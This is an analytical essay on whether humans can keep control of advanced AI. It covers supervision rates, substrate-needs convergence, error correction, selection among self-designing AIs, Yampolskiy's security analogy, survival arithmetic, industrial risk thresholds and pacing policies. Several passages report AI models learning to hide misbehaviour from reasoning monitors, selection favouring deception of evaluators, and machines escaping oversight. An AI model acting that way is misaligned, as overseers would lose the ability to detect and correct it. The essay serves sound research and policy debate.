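Most people can balance a broom upright on one hand, but hardly anyone can balance a pencil. When a broom starts to fall, its tilt roughly doubles in the fifth of a second that a person takes to react. A pencil's tilt grows about sixfold in that time. People understand pencils as well as they understand brooms, but they react too slowly to balance a pencil.

The same applies to people who supervise AI. Someone who makes one yes-or-no decision a minute supplies at most one bit a minute. If her decisions are the only source of correction, she can't stabilise a process whose errors double every 30 seconds, however intelligent she is. But if the errors don't grow, the theorem sets no minimum on the rate at which she must supply information, even if the machine works a million times faster than she does. So in Aguirre's example of the slow chief executive,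 how fast mistakes grow matters more than how fast the staff work.

A person can also get help from a simpler machine. A motor with a tilt sensor can balance a pencil while someone decides where to carry it. Nervous systems are organised similarly. *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures* (2019) develops a theory of how fast but inaccurate nerves and slow but accurate ones can together produce movement that is both fast and accurate. A fast layer only has to keep things stable, so it can be much simpler than the machine it restrains.

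The management theorist Stafford Beer thought organisations could reach the necessary variety by filtering the information that goes up to managers and amplifying the decisions that come down. A spending limit does both. A manager sets it once, a program applies it to a million payments, and she hears only about those that exceed it. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) applies Beer's ideas to AI. *The CASE Framework* (2026) recommends a similar division of labour for companies that use AI agents, in which machines absorb the variety while people set boundaries and remain responsible for the results. It argues that a one-off audit cannot be the only check on agents that keep choosing new actions.

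More capable machines can supervise too, but adding one does not necessarily increase control. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026) argues that an overseer must distinguish enough kinds of behaviour, act independently of the system it oversees, and respond quickly. A second copy of the same model might add little control because it could have the same faults.

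In experiments by Burns and colleagues in 2023, weak AI models successfully trained stronger ones. The paper's answer to this apparent counterexample is that it involves teaching rather than guarding, which is a fair distinction. A teacher can improve a student's work with a few hints, but a guard has to recognise each kind of dangerous behaviour when it happens, or block every kind with one barrier.

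Using machines for supervision also has drawbacks. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) warns that the tools people use to monitor a complex AI may themselves become "black boxes", which would make it harder to judge whether control is working. This is another reason to prefer simple tools where they are enough.

### Do the limits tell us anything?

The *Limits to Control Workshop* page announced a talk by Anders Sandberg on whether the theoretical limits are informative. It also listed a forthcoming paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron, but the paper does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

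The limits set by these theorems are informative for drones and chemical plants, because engineers can measure how fast errors grow and calculate whether a controller is good enough before they build it. They are much less informative for AI agents, because nobody has counted how many kinds of misbehaviour need different responses, or measured how quickly an agent's uncorrected mistakes multiply in a company or a power grid. Without such figures, the theorems can't show whether people will keep control of AI.

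Besides making supervisors faster or better informed, designers can reduce the number of responses a supervisor needs or slow the growth of mistakes. For example, a bank that holds every large transfer for a day gives its staff time to cancel an AI agent's mistaken payments before the recipients can spend the money.

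## Do small uncontrolled effects build up until control fails?

A bank can cancel an AI agent's mistaken payment only if somebody notices it in time. Forrest Landry, one of the participants announced for the Louisville workshop, and his collaborator Remmelt Ellen believe that some effects of a sufficiently independent machine will always go unnoticed and will eventually build up to disaster. They call this process substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material a machine is made of. In their view, what this material needs will in the end matter more than what the designers wanted, even if the machine is a superintelligence that starts out with good intentions.

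*Substrate Needs Convergence*, an online introduction to the theory, limits it to AI systems that form fully self-sufficient ecosystems and persist over time. Such systems would have to run their own mines, power stations and chip factories without people, which no AI does today.

### The argument in nine steps

Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, sets out the argument in nine steps to show that it is plausible, without endorsing it:

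1. No system can completely sense, model and influence its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will have effects that even a superintelligence cannot foresee.
3. Because of these effects, some parts of the machinery will grow or spread more than its goals require.
4. Selection will favour those parts over parts that serve the original goals.
5. Preventing this would take more control than any system can have.
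6. Parts that best meet their own needs will therefore gradually replace the others.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines will have an advantage over living things.
9. The superintelligence will therefore eventually destroy all biological life as a side effect, whatever its original values.

The limits on regulators and the physical effects that designers leave out both support the first two steps, which hardly anyone disputes. Steps 3, 4 and 6 describe evolution. The variation can come from random damage, but also from new code that a machine learns, changes in its hardware, or old parts connected in new ways.

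Suppose the machines use thousands of programs to order spare parts, and each program keeps learning. One program happens to learn a rule that sends slightly more new servers to the warehouse whose computers run that program. More servers then run the program and order still more servers. Nobody planned this, and the program doesn't need to have growth as a goal. According to Step 5, the superintelligence could not find and correct enough of these changes to stay as it was.

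Step 7 is weaker than it looks. Ellen (2023) points out in *The Control Problem* that making chips requires temperatures above 1,400 °C, which would burn a human body, but the heat stays inside a furnace, and people live next to chip factories. Ellen accepts that machines can control temperature locally and says they would need innumerable other conditions, but doesn't show that these conflict with human life. Competition for land and energy would be a simpler reason to expect conflict, and it wouldn't require machines to be hostile to people.

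One reader suggested that the machines could use the rest of the solar system instead. Ellen answered that a population of machines does not decide together, so even if many left, those that stayed would keep multiplying on Earth. Petillo treats step 8 as plausible and leaves others to judge how likely it is.

### The decisive step

Readers on both sides of the discussion under Petillo's summary agreed that step 5 was the crux. Petillo says that proving it is beyond the scope of the summary, and offers an illustration instead. The molecules of a gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so the pressure is predictable. When three bodies orbit each other, however, even a tiny error in measuring their positions grows until the prediction is useless. Petillo suggests that if the world is more like the three bodies, a superintelligence could not model it well enough to control its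 own effects.

Long-range prediction can fail, but control may not require it. The James Webb Space Telescope follows an unstable orbit, in which the gravity of the Sun and the Earth would make small errors grow if uncorrected. Its operators keep it in that orbit with short engine burns about every three weeks. They don't have to know where it would drift in ten years, as long as they correct its path before the error gets too large.

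Petillo also says that the gap between necessary and possible control is a difference in kind, which more intelligence could not close. Proving this would first require a scale for comparing the two amounts. The data-rate theorem provides one for simple unstable systems, and on that scale a controller can often supply more than the minimum. A proof of step 5 would therefore have to identify something about self-sufficient, learning machines that prevents any controller from doing the same.

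Landry and Ellen do not seem to have published such a proof. Landry's main statement is a dialogue called *No People as Pets*, which *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* summarises for general readers. Ellen's essay leaves out the formal reasoning to keep it brief. Landry has written a formal argument in his own notation, but Ellen says it is not a mathematical proof. They have worked with Anders Sandberg on a mathematical model of "hashiness", their term for how thoroughly a system mixes information. The hashier a system is, the harder it should be for a simpler controller to tell which of the system's outputs are safe. The paper on control limits that Sandberg and two colleagues announced might supply part of a proof once it appears.

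A reader who requested a link to the proof was asked to be patient, because impossibility proofs can use unfamiliar language, as Gödel's did. That is reasonable, but step 5 remains a conjecture until other people can check the proof.

### Must errors build up?

Another reader objected that engineers make mistakes and still run complicated systems with very low failure rates. They add backups, leave safety margins and correct small errors before they combine. The reader argued that a superintelligence should be even better at this.

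In reply, a defender of the theory cited the Boeing 737 MAX 9 that lost a panel in flight in January 2024, after workers had failed to refit four bolts. Boeing and its regulator had procedures that should have prevented this, and the two earlier 737 MAX crashes had given them good reason to be careful. But the example supports the objection at least as well, because the regulator grounded similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them, which kept the mistake from spreading through the fleet.

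Defenders' better reply is that a machine that keeps learning keeps creating new kinds of error. Backups work well in aircraft partly because the software does not change during a flight. Engineers also usually find a design easier to control as they learn more about it, but a learning machine changes while they study it. Ellen adds that error correction removes the harmful variants it can detect and leaves the others to spread. Selection can therefore act on effects that nobody monitors, much as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria.

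Other readers accepted that there would be pressure to expand but denied that expansion was inevitable. One pointed to India, where most Hindus have refused for many generations to eat cattle, although they could use the meat. Another suggested an economic reason for the custom, since a poor family can let its cow graze on other people's land. In that case, they may be giving up less than it seems. Ellen objected to the comparison because people who keep a custom depend on their neighbours, while a self-sufficient machine would not depend on people. This difference makes restraint less likely, but not impossible.

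If Landry and Ellen are right, a well-meaning superintelligence might work this out and shut itself down while it still cared about people. A defender of the theory answered that it might have other goals by then, or might never have cared about people. The first reply depends on how fast its goals change. The second doesn't answer the objection, because the theory is supposed to hold even if the superintelligence does care at first.

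Petillo's summary gives no time scale. One reader remarked that everything possible happens in infinite time, so the question is whether it happens soon enough to matter. Petillo replied that the argument does not assume infinite time. Ellen's essay gives a period of "decades to centuries" and reports Landry's estimate that ecosystem-wide extinction would take less than 500 years. Ellen's reasons are that machines could reuse existing code and could produce new hardware in days or months. *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* adds that they could send code across the planet within seconds.

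These are good reasons to expect selection to work faster on machines than on animals, but nobody can calculate the 500-year figure from them. The time depends heavily on how large an advantage the spreading parts have. If the program that orders extra servers starts as one in every 10,000 programs and its numbers grow 1% a month faster than the others', it will make up half of them after about 77 years. With an advantage of 0.01% a month, this would take about 7,700 years, which gives the superintelligence much longer to notice.

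### Voting among unreliable parts

The theory of error correction shows when errors cancel. Suppose three copies of a computer each give a wrong answer 1% of the time, and the machine accepts the majority's answer. If *p* is the chance that one copy fails, and failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

which is about 0.03% when *p* is 1%. More copies help further, as long as each is right more often than wrong.

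| Chance that each copy fails | Three copies fail | Five copies fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |

The part that counts the votes can fail too. The mathematician John von Neumann dealt with this problem in *Probabilistic Logics* (1956), where he showed how to build a reliable machine entirely from unreliable components. In one version, a large bundle of wires carries each signal. At every step, each new wire takes the majority value of three wires chosen at random from the previous bundle, but the component that does this makes an error with probability *ε*. If a share *x* of the wires is wrong before the step, the share afterwards will be

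*x*′ = *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*x*² − 2*x*³)

With *ε* at 1%, the share of wrong wires settles at about 1%, however many steps follow. With *ε* at 20%, it climbs towards half and the signal disappears. Errors build up in this design only when *ε* is above a threshold of one-sixth.

Any finite bundle can fail, because most of its wires could go wrong at once by chance. But the risk falls extremely fast as the bundle grows. For a related design whose components fail once in 200 operations, von Neumann estimated that going from 5,000 wires to 10,000 would cut the chance of a wrong result from about four in a million to less than two in ten billion. A machine like this will eventually fail if it runs forever, but a large enough bundle can make the expected time to failure longer than the age of the universe.

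Computers can also copy programs almost perfectly. If a machine compares a 256-bit checksum of each copy with that of the original, a randomly damaged copy will pass about once in 10⁷⁷ tries. Damage during copying would then hardly ever produce variants for selection to act on.

Small errors therefore do not have to build up, even in a very large machine. But von Neumann's method requires a definite right answer at each step, and a checksum can only show whether two programs are the same. A program that has learned something should differ from its earlier version, so to check it, the machine would need a way to tell useful changes from harmful ones. Ellen's argument depends on changes that come from learning.

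### Faults that copies share

Voting, like a spare computer, works much less well if the copies tend to fail together. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment testing whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, for a system that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran every program on a million inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, but on 1,255 inputs at least two failed together, and on two inputs eight of them did. This was far more than independent failures could explain. Some inputs were harder than others, and programmers working separately made mistakes on the same ones.

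Even a few shared faults can cancel much of the benefit of voting. If each of three copies still fails 1% of the time, but one failure in ten has a cause that affects all three, the majority is wrong about 0.12% of the time instead of 0.03%. Even a hundred copies would not bring this below 0.1%, because shared causes would still make all of them fail that often.

For the same reason, copies of one AI model could vote unanimously and be wrong, and even an overseer trained separately on similar data may share some of their blind spots, as the programmers did. Adding an independent check, such as a spending limit, can help more than adding another hundred copies.

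### What selection favours

Step 4, that selection favours growth, depends on more conditions than Petillo suggests in calling it uncontroversial. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich follow the biologist Richard Lewontin in listing three requirements for natural selection: individuals must vary, they must pass on their differences, and the differences must affect how well they reproduce. Even when all three hold, selection may not produce better reproducers if offspring differ greatly from their parents.

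*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. Each system's share of that power is its fitness. Fitness can fall towards zero, for example if every system designs just one successor that is always a little less fit than itself. But the paper proves that if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of founding a line of exact copies, fitness rises to the highest level that any system can reach. Accurate copying therefore prevents accidental variants, but it also preserves any successful variant that gets past the checks.

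In Harris's model, selection need not go against human interests, because people control the computing power. But if a system can get more computing power by deceiving the people who judge it, selection favours deception as well as ability. Harris therefore suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find conditions under which selection would favour AI that helps people. Being helpful slows a model's growth somewhat in normal times. But copies of the same model can all fail at once, and if people then restore only the models that have been helpful, helpfulness improves a model's chances of recovering. This works only if people can tell which models were helpful and the models need people to restore them. Once machines can restore themselves well enough, selection favours no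 helpfulness at all, even if people judge perfectly.

This partly supports Landry and Ellen, whose theory is about machines that no longer need people. That condition is important because AI systems that cannot restore themselves in Lo and Zhao's model cannot drive the human population to zero. As the population shrinks, it can restore fewer of them.

Lo and Zhao also find that punishing bad behaviour more severely can make things worse if people judge imperfectly, because evasion may then be more rewarding than obedience. They cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but learned to hide it. This supports Ellen's claim that correction can select for what it fails to detect, although the researchers were training the models, not letting them compete to survive.

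Biologists and philosophers disagree about how soon AI might evolve outside human control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry want human control over the reproduction of AI to be "absolute and complete". According to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, they expect any imperfect control to select for traits that escape it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that this danger is not imminent. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that people should take precautions against irreversible damage without waiting for certainty.

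A commenter on Boudry's newsletter called computer viruses a natural experiment. They have spread since the 1980s without taking over the internet. This is some evidence that defenders can keep up with self-copying code. It is weaker evidence about machines that can redesign themselves, because people wrote most of those viruses and the changes to them.

### Cancer

Cancer is the closest biological parallel to a part that grows at the expense of the whole. A human body contains trillions of cells, and many of them divide repeatedly. Cells repair most damage to their DNA, badly damaged cells usually destroy themselves, and the immune system kills many of those that don't. These defenses work for nearly every cell, but a single cell that escapes them can multiply into a fatal cancer. About one person in five develops cancer.

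Petillo uses the comparison with an immune system to show that some variants could escape suppression. A superintelligence might do better than an immune system because of its intelligence, or worse because of its size and complexity. Petillo considers this a question of likelihood, which the summary does not try to answer.

A larger system can be safer than a smaller one if its defences improve faster than its risks grow. Elephants, for example, seem to die of cancer less often than people, even though they have dozens of times as many cells in which it could start. They have about 20 copies of a gene that stops damaged cells from multiplying, while people have one.

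Ellen would reply that elephants evolved these defences because an elephant that dies young leaves fewer calves. A safeguard that protects people would bring a self-sufficient machine no such benefit and would slow its growth, so Ellen expects selection to remove it, as it would remove an immune system that killed healthy gut bacteria. But selection can remove a safeguard only if some versions lack it. If every part of the machine carried an exact copy, and nothing could run without one, selection would have no variation to act on. The question is again whether the machine could check every change to itself, including changes that bypass the safeguard without altering it.

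The comparison is less comforting for a single machine system that covered the Earth. Cancer nearly always dies with its host, so the species survives even though some of its members die. The machine system would have no others to replace it, and its defences would have to last much longer than an elephant's lifetime.

### Variation, detection and copying

The dispute would be easier to settle if researchers knew how often harmful variants arise, how many of them the checks miss, and how far the missed ones spread. Let *R* be the average number of new copies that each copy of a variant makes before something removes it. If *R* is below 1, the variant eventually dies out, and one escaped copy leads on average to 1/(1 − *R*) copies in total, including itself, which is two copies when *R* is 0.5. If *R* is above 1, the variant can keep spreading until it runs out of resources.

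Control over copying can therefore be incomplete, as long as it keeps *R* below 1 for every kind of variant. An average below 1 is not enough. Suppose 1,000 variants escape, and *R* is 0.5 for 900 of them and 1.1 for the other 100, which are harder to detect. The average is 0.56, but after ten rounds of copying there will be about one variant of the first kind and about 260 of the second. This example illustrates Ellen's argument, which is valid if a variant with *R* above 1 exists and the checks do not improve in time.

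How often variants arise matters too. In *Evolutionary AI Control*, Cadotte (2026) proves that the number of unauthorised copies can grow without limit even if each line of them dies out, as long as a growing authorised population keeps producing new ones.

Nobody can measure these quantities for self-sufficient machines, because there are none. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for regulators to assess how capable AI deployments already are of evolving, and to set measurable thresholds for action. Researchers could start with a closed network of AI agents that pass code or instructions to each other. They could plant harmless variants, some easy to detect and some hard, and count the copies. If *R* stayed below 1 for every kind of variant as the network grew and its agents became more capable, step 5 would look doubtful. If some kind kept spreading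 despite the best available checks, and improved checks only led to variants that were harder to find, that would be the first experimental support for Landry and Ellen's argument.

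## If control is never complete, how much is enough?

Landry and Ellen expect control to fail because small effects build up. Yampolskiy reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI safety with computer security, where defenders expect some attacks to succeed and repair the damage afterwards. He argues that this approach won't work for superintelligence, because a single failure could kill everyone. If he is right, even very good control will not be enough.

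### The security analogy

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) compares AI safety with other kinds of security. It proposes a "Fundamental Theorem of Security", that every security system will eventually fail, and advises anyone whose system has not failed yet to "just wait longer". Thieves have picked locks, prisoners have escaped from the most secure prisons, and hackers have broken into networks. Most of these failures did limited damage, and the victims could improve their defences afterwards. A superintelligence might leave nobody to do that. Security staff therefore try to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety would have to prevent every one, which the paper describes as unachievable.

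In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), Yampolskiy compared the control of superintelligence to a "perpetual safety machine", as impossible as perpetual motion. He said developers would have to write the most complex software ever, get it right the first time and keep it free of bugs for 100 years or more. *Designing for perpetual control* quotes a fuller version, in which the software also keeps rewriting itself, so someone would have to guarantee that each new version was as safe as the last.

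Yampolskiy generalises the "theorem" from examples and offers no proof. No observation could refute it either, because a system that has worked for a thousand years might still fail tomorrow. "Failure" is also defined so broadly that the 2016 paper's list of AI failures includes a Go program that lost one game to a world champion but won the match four games to one. Fridman objected in the interview that there is a big leap between doing something unintended and destroying civilisation. Yampolskiy replied that the damage grows with what a system can do. This is reasonable, but it means that the size and frequency of failures matter more than the fact that they happen.

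Perpetual motion is impossible because friction takes a little energy from a machine on every turn and nothing replaces it. A small, constant chance of disaster would wear away humanity's prospects in much the same way. But a clock runs for as long as somebody winds it, and people can similarly keep repairing and improving their safeguards. The comparison with perpetual motion is a good argument against a safeguard that has to last for ever without further work, but it doesn't show that the chance of disaster must stay the same from year to year.

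### Is a machine like an attacker?

Yampolskiy is right that controlling AI resembles computer security in several ways. Nobody can list every flaw in a large computer system, and a machine with harmful goals would search for them. Yampolskiy accepts that defenders could keep up for a while, but expects the gap in intelligence to become too wide for them to continue, because they have to protect everything and an attacker needs only one way in.

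However, developers can shape a machine's goals, which no bank can do with burglars. They can also copy the machine, run the copies through thousands of simulated situations, examine its internal workings and decide not to release it. These advantages are limited because a neural network may have learned a different goal from the one its developers intended, and a capable machine might behave well only when it recognised a test. Still, developers would need much weaker controls if they could give most machines good goals.

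Yampolskiy's reply to this is what he calls the "Safe Human Problem". Parents, teachers, priests and lawmakers have tried for thousands of years to give people good values, and people still lie, steal and kill. He thinks the best we can hope for is to reduce such behaviour to a level that society can survive. But society has survived, although nobody has ever had full control of anyone. One reason is that most people can do only limited harm before others stop them. Yampolskiy's own example of dictators, who commit the worst crimes when nobody can stop them, supports this. It is a reason to limit the power of any one AI system, as well as to worry about its values.

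Limits on losses also explain why people put up with insecure systems. Fraud costs roughly seven cents for every $100 spent on payment cards, and banks can usually refund the victims. Nobody would use cards if one stolen number could empty every account in the world. A company that gives an AI agent a small budget limits its losses too, but Yampolskiy is worried about AI systems where a single failure could harm everyone.

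An AI system could move from one situation to the other without anyone deciding that it should. Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. The trigger could be a harmful goal or an ordinary malfunction, so the danger would remain even if researchers could give machines exactly the goals they wanted. Stix and colleagues recommend holding this state in "perennial suspension" through monitoring, restrictions on what AI systems may do, and emergency plans. Unlike complete control, this seems possible, but people would have to keep doing it indefinitely.

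Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to break the arguments of guests on Fridman's podcast into separate premises. They compared Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the danger is overstated. Both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each advance, as they have in the past. For example, a personal AI assistant could block another AI's attempts to manipulate its owner, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Security already works like this, but this approach depends on people surviving the first attack of each kind.

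### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose the chance of disaster in any year, given that none has happened before, is 0.1%. The chance of avoiding disaster for 100 years is then 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. For 1,000 years it is about 37%, and over longer periods it falls towards zero, as Yampolskiy's "theorem" predicts.

But the yearly chance may change. If it is *p*₁ in the first year, *p*₂ in the second and so on, the chance of surviving *n* years is

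*S*(*n*) = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) ... (1 − *pₙ*)

As long as no single year makes disaster certain, this product stays above some fixed level for ever if the yearly chances add up to a finite total, and falls to zero if they don't. Three cases that all start at 0.1% have very different results:

| Yearly chance of disaster | Survival for 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
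| Falls to a half after 20 years, a third after 40, a quarter after 60 and so on | 96% | 92% | 88% |
| Halves every decade | 98% | 98% | 98% |

If the chance halves every decade, survival never falls below about 98%. The middle row is closer to something Yampolskiy accepts. According to von Wendt and Ellen's summary of his argument, he thinks people can make AI "safer in proportion to our efforts". Suppose people have done 20 years of safety work, continue at the same rate, and the risk is inversely proportional to the total work done. Disaster is then certain eventually, but the chance of having avoided it stays above 50% for more than a million times the present age of the universe. The certainty that a system will eventually fail therefore need not matter to anyone.

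Risks do sometimes fall this fast. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra reported in 2024 that the chance of dying on a commercial flight had roughly halved every decade since the late 1960s, from one death per 350,000 passenger boardings to one per 13.7 million. But airlines achieved much of this by investigating crashes, and Yampolskiy argues that nobody would be left to investigate the worst AI disaster. Developers would have to learn from smaller failures and near misses, which might not show what a far more capable system would do.

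The risk could also rise. If it started at 0.1% a year and doubled every decade, the chance of surviving a century would be about three in a million. Yampolskiy expects something like this, because AI systems keep improving and the damage they can do grows with their abilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects the idea of a "fixed, random probability of disaster" and says he believes careful choices can make the risk very small, though never zero. The arithmetic is consistent with both views, and choosing between them requires knowing whether safeguards will improve faster than the danger grows.

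The starting risk matters as much as the trend. If the yearly chance of disaster began at 5% and halved every decade, the chance of surviving for ever would be only about 36%, and most of the danger would come in the first 20 years.

### How other fields set an acceptable risk

Regulators in other dangerous industries accept some risk. In aviation, American and European guidance allows a failure that would probably destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The regulators derived this figure from experience. Serious accidents were happening about once in a million hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them, or one every ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible failures of this kind, so they allowed each a hundredth of that rate. They also require that no single fault can cause such a disaster.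 Butler and Finelli calculated that test flights cannot confirm a rate this low, so engineers combine the known failure rates of individual parts and follow strict procedures when they write software.

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident, which at the time meant about one chance in two million a year. Engineers turn this into working targets, such as limiting severe core damage to once in 10,000 years of reactor operation. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima severely damaged five cores, or one for every 4,000 years of operation. The American target did not apply to the Soviet and Japanese plants, but the record is still a reason to be careful with calculated risks.

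British law relies on a procedure more than a number. Employers have to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", often shortened to ALARP. A court explained in 1949, after a miner died in a rockfall, that an employer may leave a risk in place only if removing it would cost grossly more than the risk justifies. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the law, added rough limits in 2001:

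| Yearly chance that the activity kills a given person | How the HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable, except in unusual circumstances |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

For example, suppose a machine has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing its operator. Over 20 years, it would cause 0.002 deaths on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, removing the risk is worth £4,000. The owner would have to buy a £6,000 guard, because £6,000 is not grossly more than £4,000, but would not have to buy a £1 million one.

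These methods are hard to apply to advanced AI. Engineers know how often valves and pumps break, but nobody has comparable figures for how often a highly capable machine would pursue a harmful goal. A machine that looks for gaps in its safeguards doesn't fail at random, so multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards could greatly underestimate the risk.

The limits also apply to the risk to each individual, not to humanity as a whole. An AI system with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone would be "broadly acceptable" by that measure. But with eight billion people alive, that chance amounts to an average of 8,000 deaths a year, and the deaths would all come in one event that killed everyone. The HSE has a separate guideline for large accidents, which treats one that kills 50 people as intolerable if it is likely more than once in 5,000 years, but no regulator has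 set a figure for one that kills eight billion.

Weighing costs against lives does not settle how much control is enough either. If the alternative is extinction, almost any precaution seems worth its cost, so a developer following the British rule would rarely have a reason to stop adding more. But delay may also lead to deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

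Showing that a risk fails these standards is easier than showing that it meets them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. They call this unacceptable, because the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Spread evenly over 30 years, a 10% chance is about 0.35% a year, or 35 times the HSE's limit for the public. The 10% is an opinion and may be much too high, but anyone who believes it cannot consistently call the risk tolerable by other industries' standards. Scher and colleagues note that Amodei himself has put the chance of a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%.

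### Prohibition until people can show control

One policy is not to build superintelligence until the risk is known to be low. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, proposes prohibiting its development until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. More than 71,000 people had signed by July 2026. Its organisers do not oppose all AI. Their announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, argues that AI tools could help people flourish and solve pressing problems.

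The statement requires consensus rather than proof, so its signatories could accept less than full control. It doesn't specify how low the risk must be, and scientists who agreed on the evidence might still disagree about that. If Yampolskiy is right that nobody can control a superintelligence, the consensus should never form, and the prohibition would be permanent.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted a treaty to put such a prohibition into effect. The United States and China would lead it, and it would work as follows:

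- Nobody could train an AI model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Several models that already existed in 2025 had used slightly more than this.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval and monitoring.
- Owners of more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.
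- Governments would restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to enforce.

The drafters admit that this would sacrifice some of AI's benefits, give up America's lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also admit that governments do not yet have the will to agree to it. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The draft covers research as well as chips because a model trained within the limit could become dangerous as programmers find more efficient methods.

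Yampolskiy has changed his mind about this policy. In 2016 he saw no conceivable way to stop people from building general AI, and thought the first one might be built in a garage. By 2024 he was saying that the only way to win was not to build it. So far, the most capable models have needed thousands of expensive chips, which inspectors could find much more easily than a computer in a garage.

### Limits on autonomy and on pace

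A less drastic policy is to keep building AI but avoid the most dangerous combinations of properties. Mitchell and colleagues would rule out fully autonomous agents, and Aguirre would rule out systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. Both proposals allow very capable tools. But a company can turn a tool into an agent by adding software that runs it in a loop, so a regulator would have to watch how people use a model as well as how developers train it.

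In November 2026 the news site Axios reported a debate over whether people should eventually hand some decisions to superintelligent systems. Amodei replied that people should never "surrender human free will" to AI, which should stay subject to democratic processes. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, separates the question of whether machines should govern people from the question of whether they should do more of people's work and analysis independently. A country could forbid the first and allow the second. But the two would differ little in practice if officials came to rely on analysis they could no longer check.

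Amodei's own policy is to slow down without stopping. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His November essay outlines a law with five elements:

- developers assess the risks of their models
- outsiders test and audit them
- independent evaluators work inside the companies
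- speed limits prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- the most advanced developers slow down enough for safety work to keep up.

Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, wants federal law to set a minimum that American states can exceed. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and its methods for making the model behave as intended. It will wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making later ones more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this waiting period could get longer.

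A delay reduces the total risk only if people use the time to make AI safer. In the example where the yearly chance of disaster starts at 5% and halves every decade, suppose people waited ten years before building the dangerous systems and safety work continued at the same speed. The risk would then start at 2.5%, and the chance of surviving forever would rise from 36% to about 60%. A six-week delay would add only a fraction of a percentage point. Amodei describes his company's waiting period as a small first step, and a delay that every developer had to observe could be much longer. The calculation also depends on researchers making progress without the dangerous systems to study, which may not be possible.

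Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing the race down. Amodei's November plan partly answers the objection, because most of it would be law. Until legislators pass such a law, each company decides how long to wait, and a company with shareholders has a reason to keep the wait short.

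### Impossible or only unsolved?

Whether more alignment research is worthwhile depends partly on what "impossible" means. Such research tries to give AI the goals its developers intend. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky points out that calling safe AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible design for a mind, so a single counterexample would refute it. He compares this to declaring that nobody can build a heavier-than-air flying machine or reach the Moon. He thought it more likely that a solution existed but nobody would find it in time.

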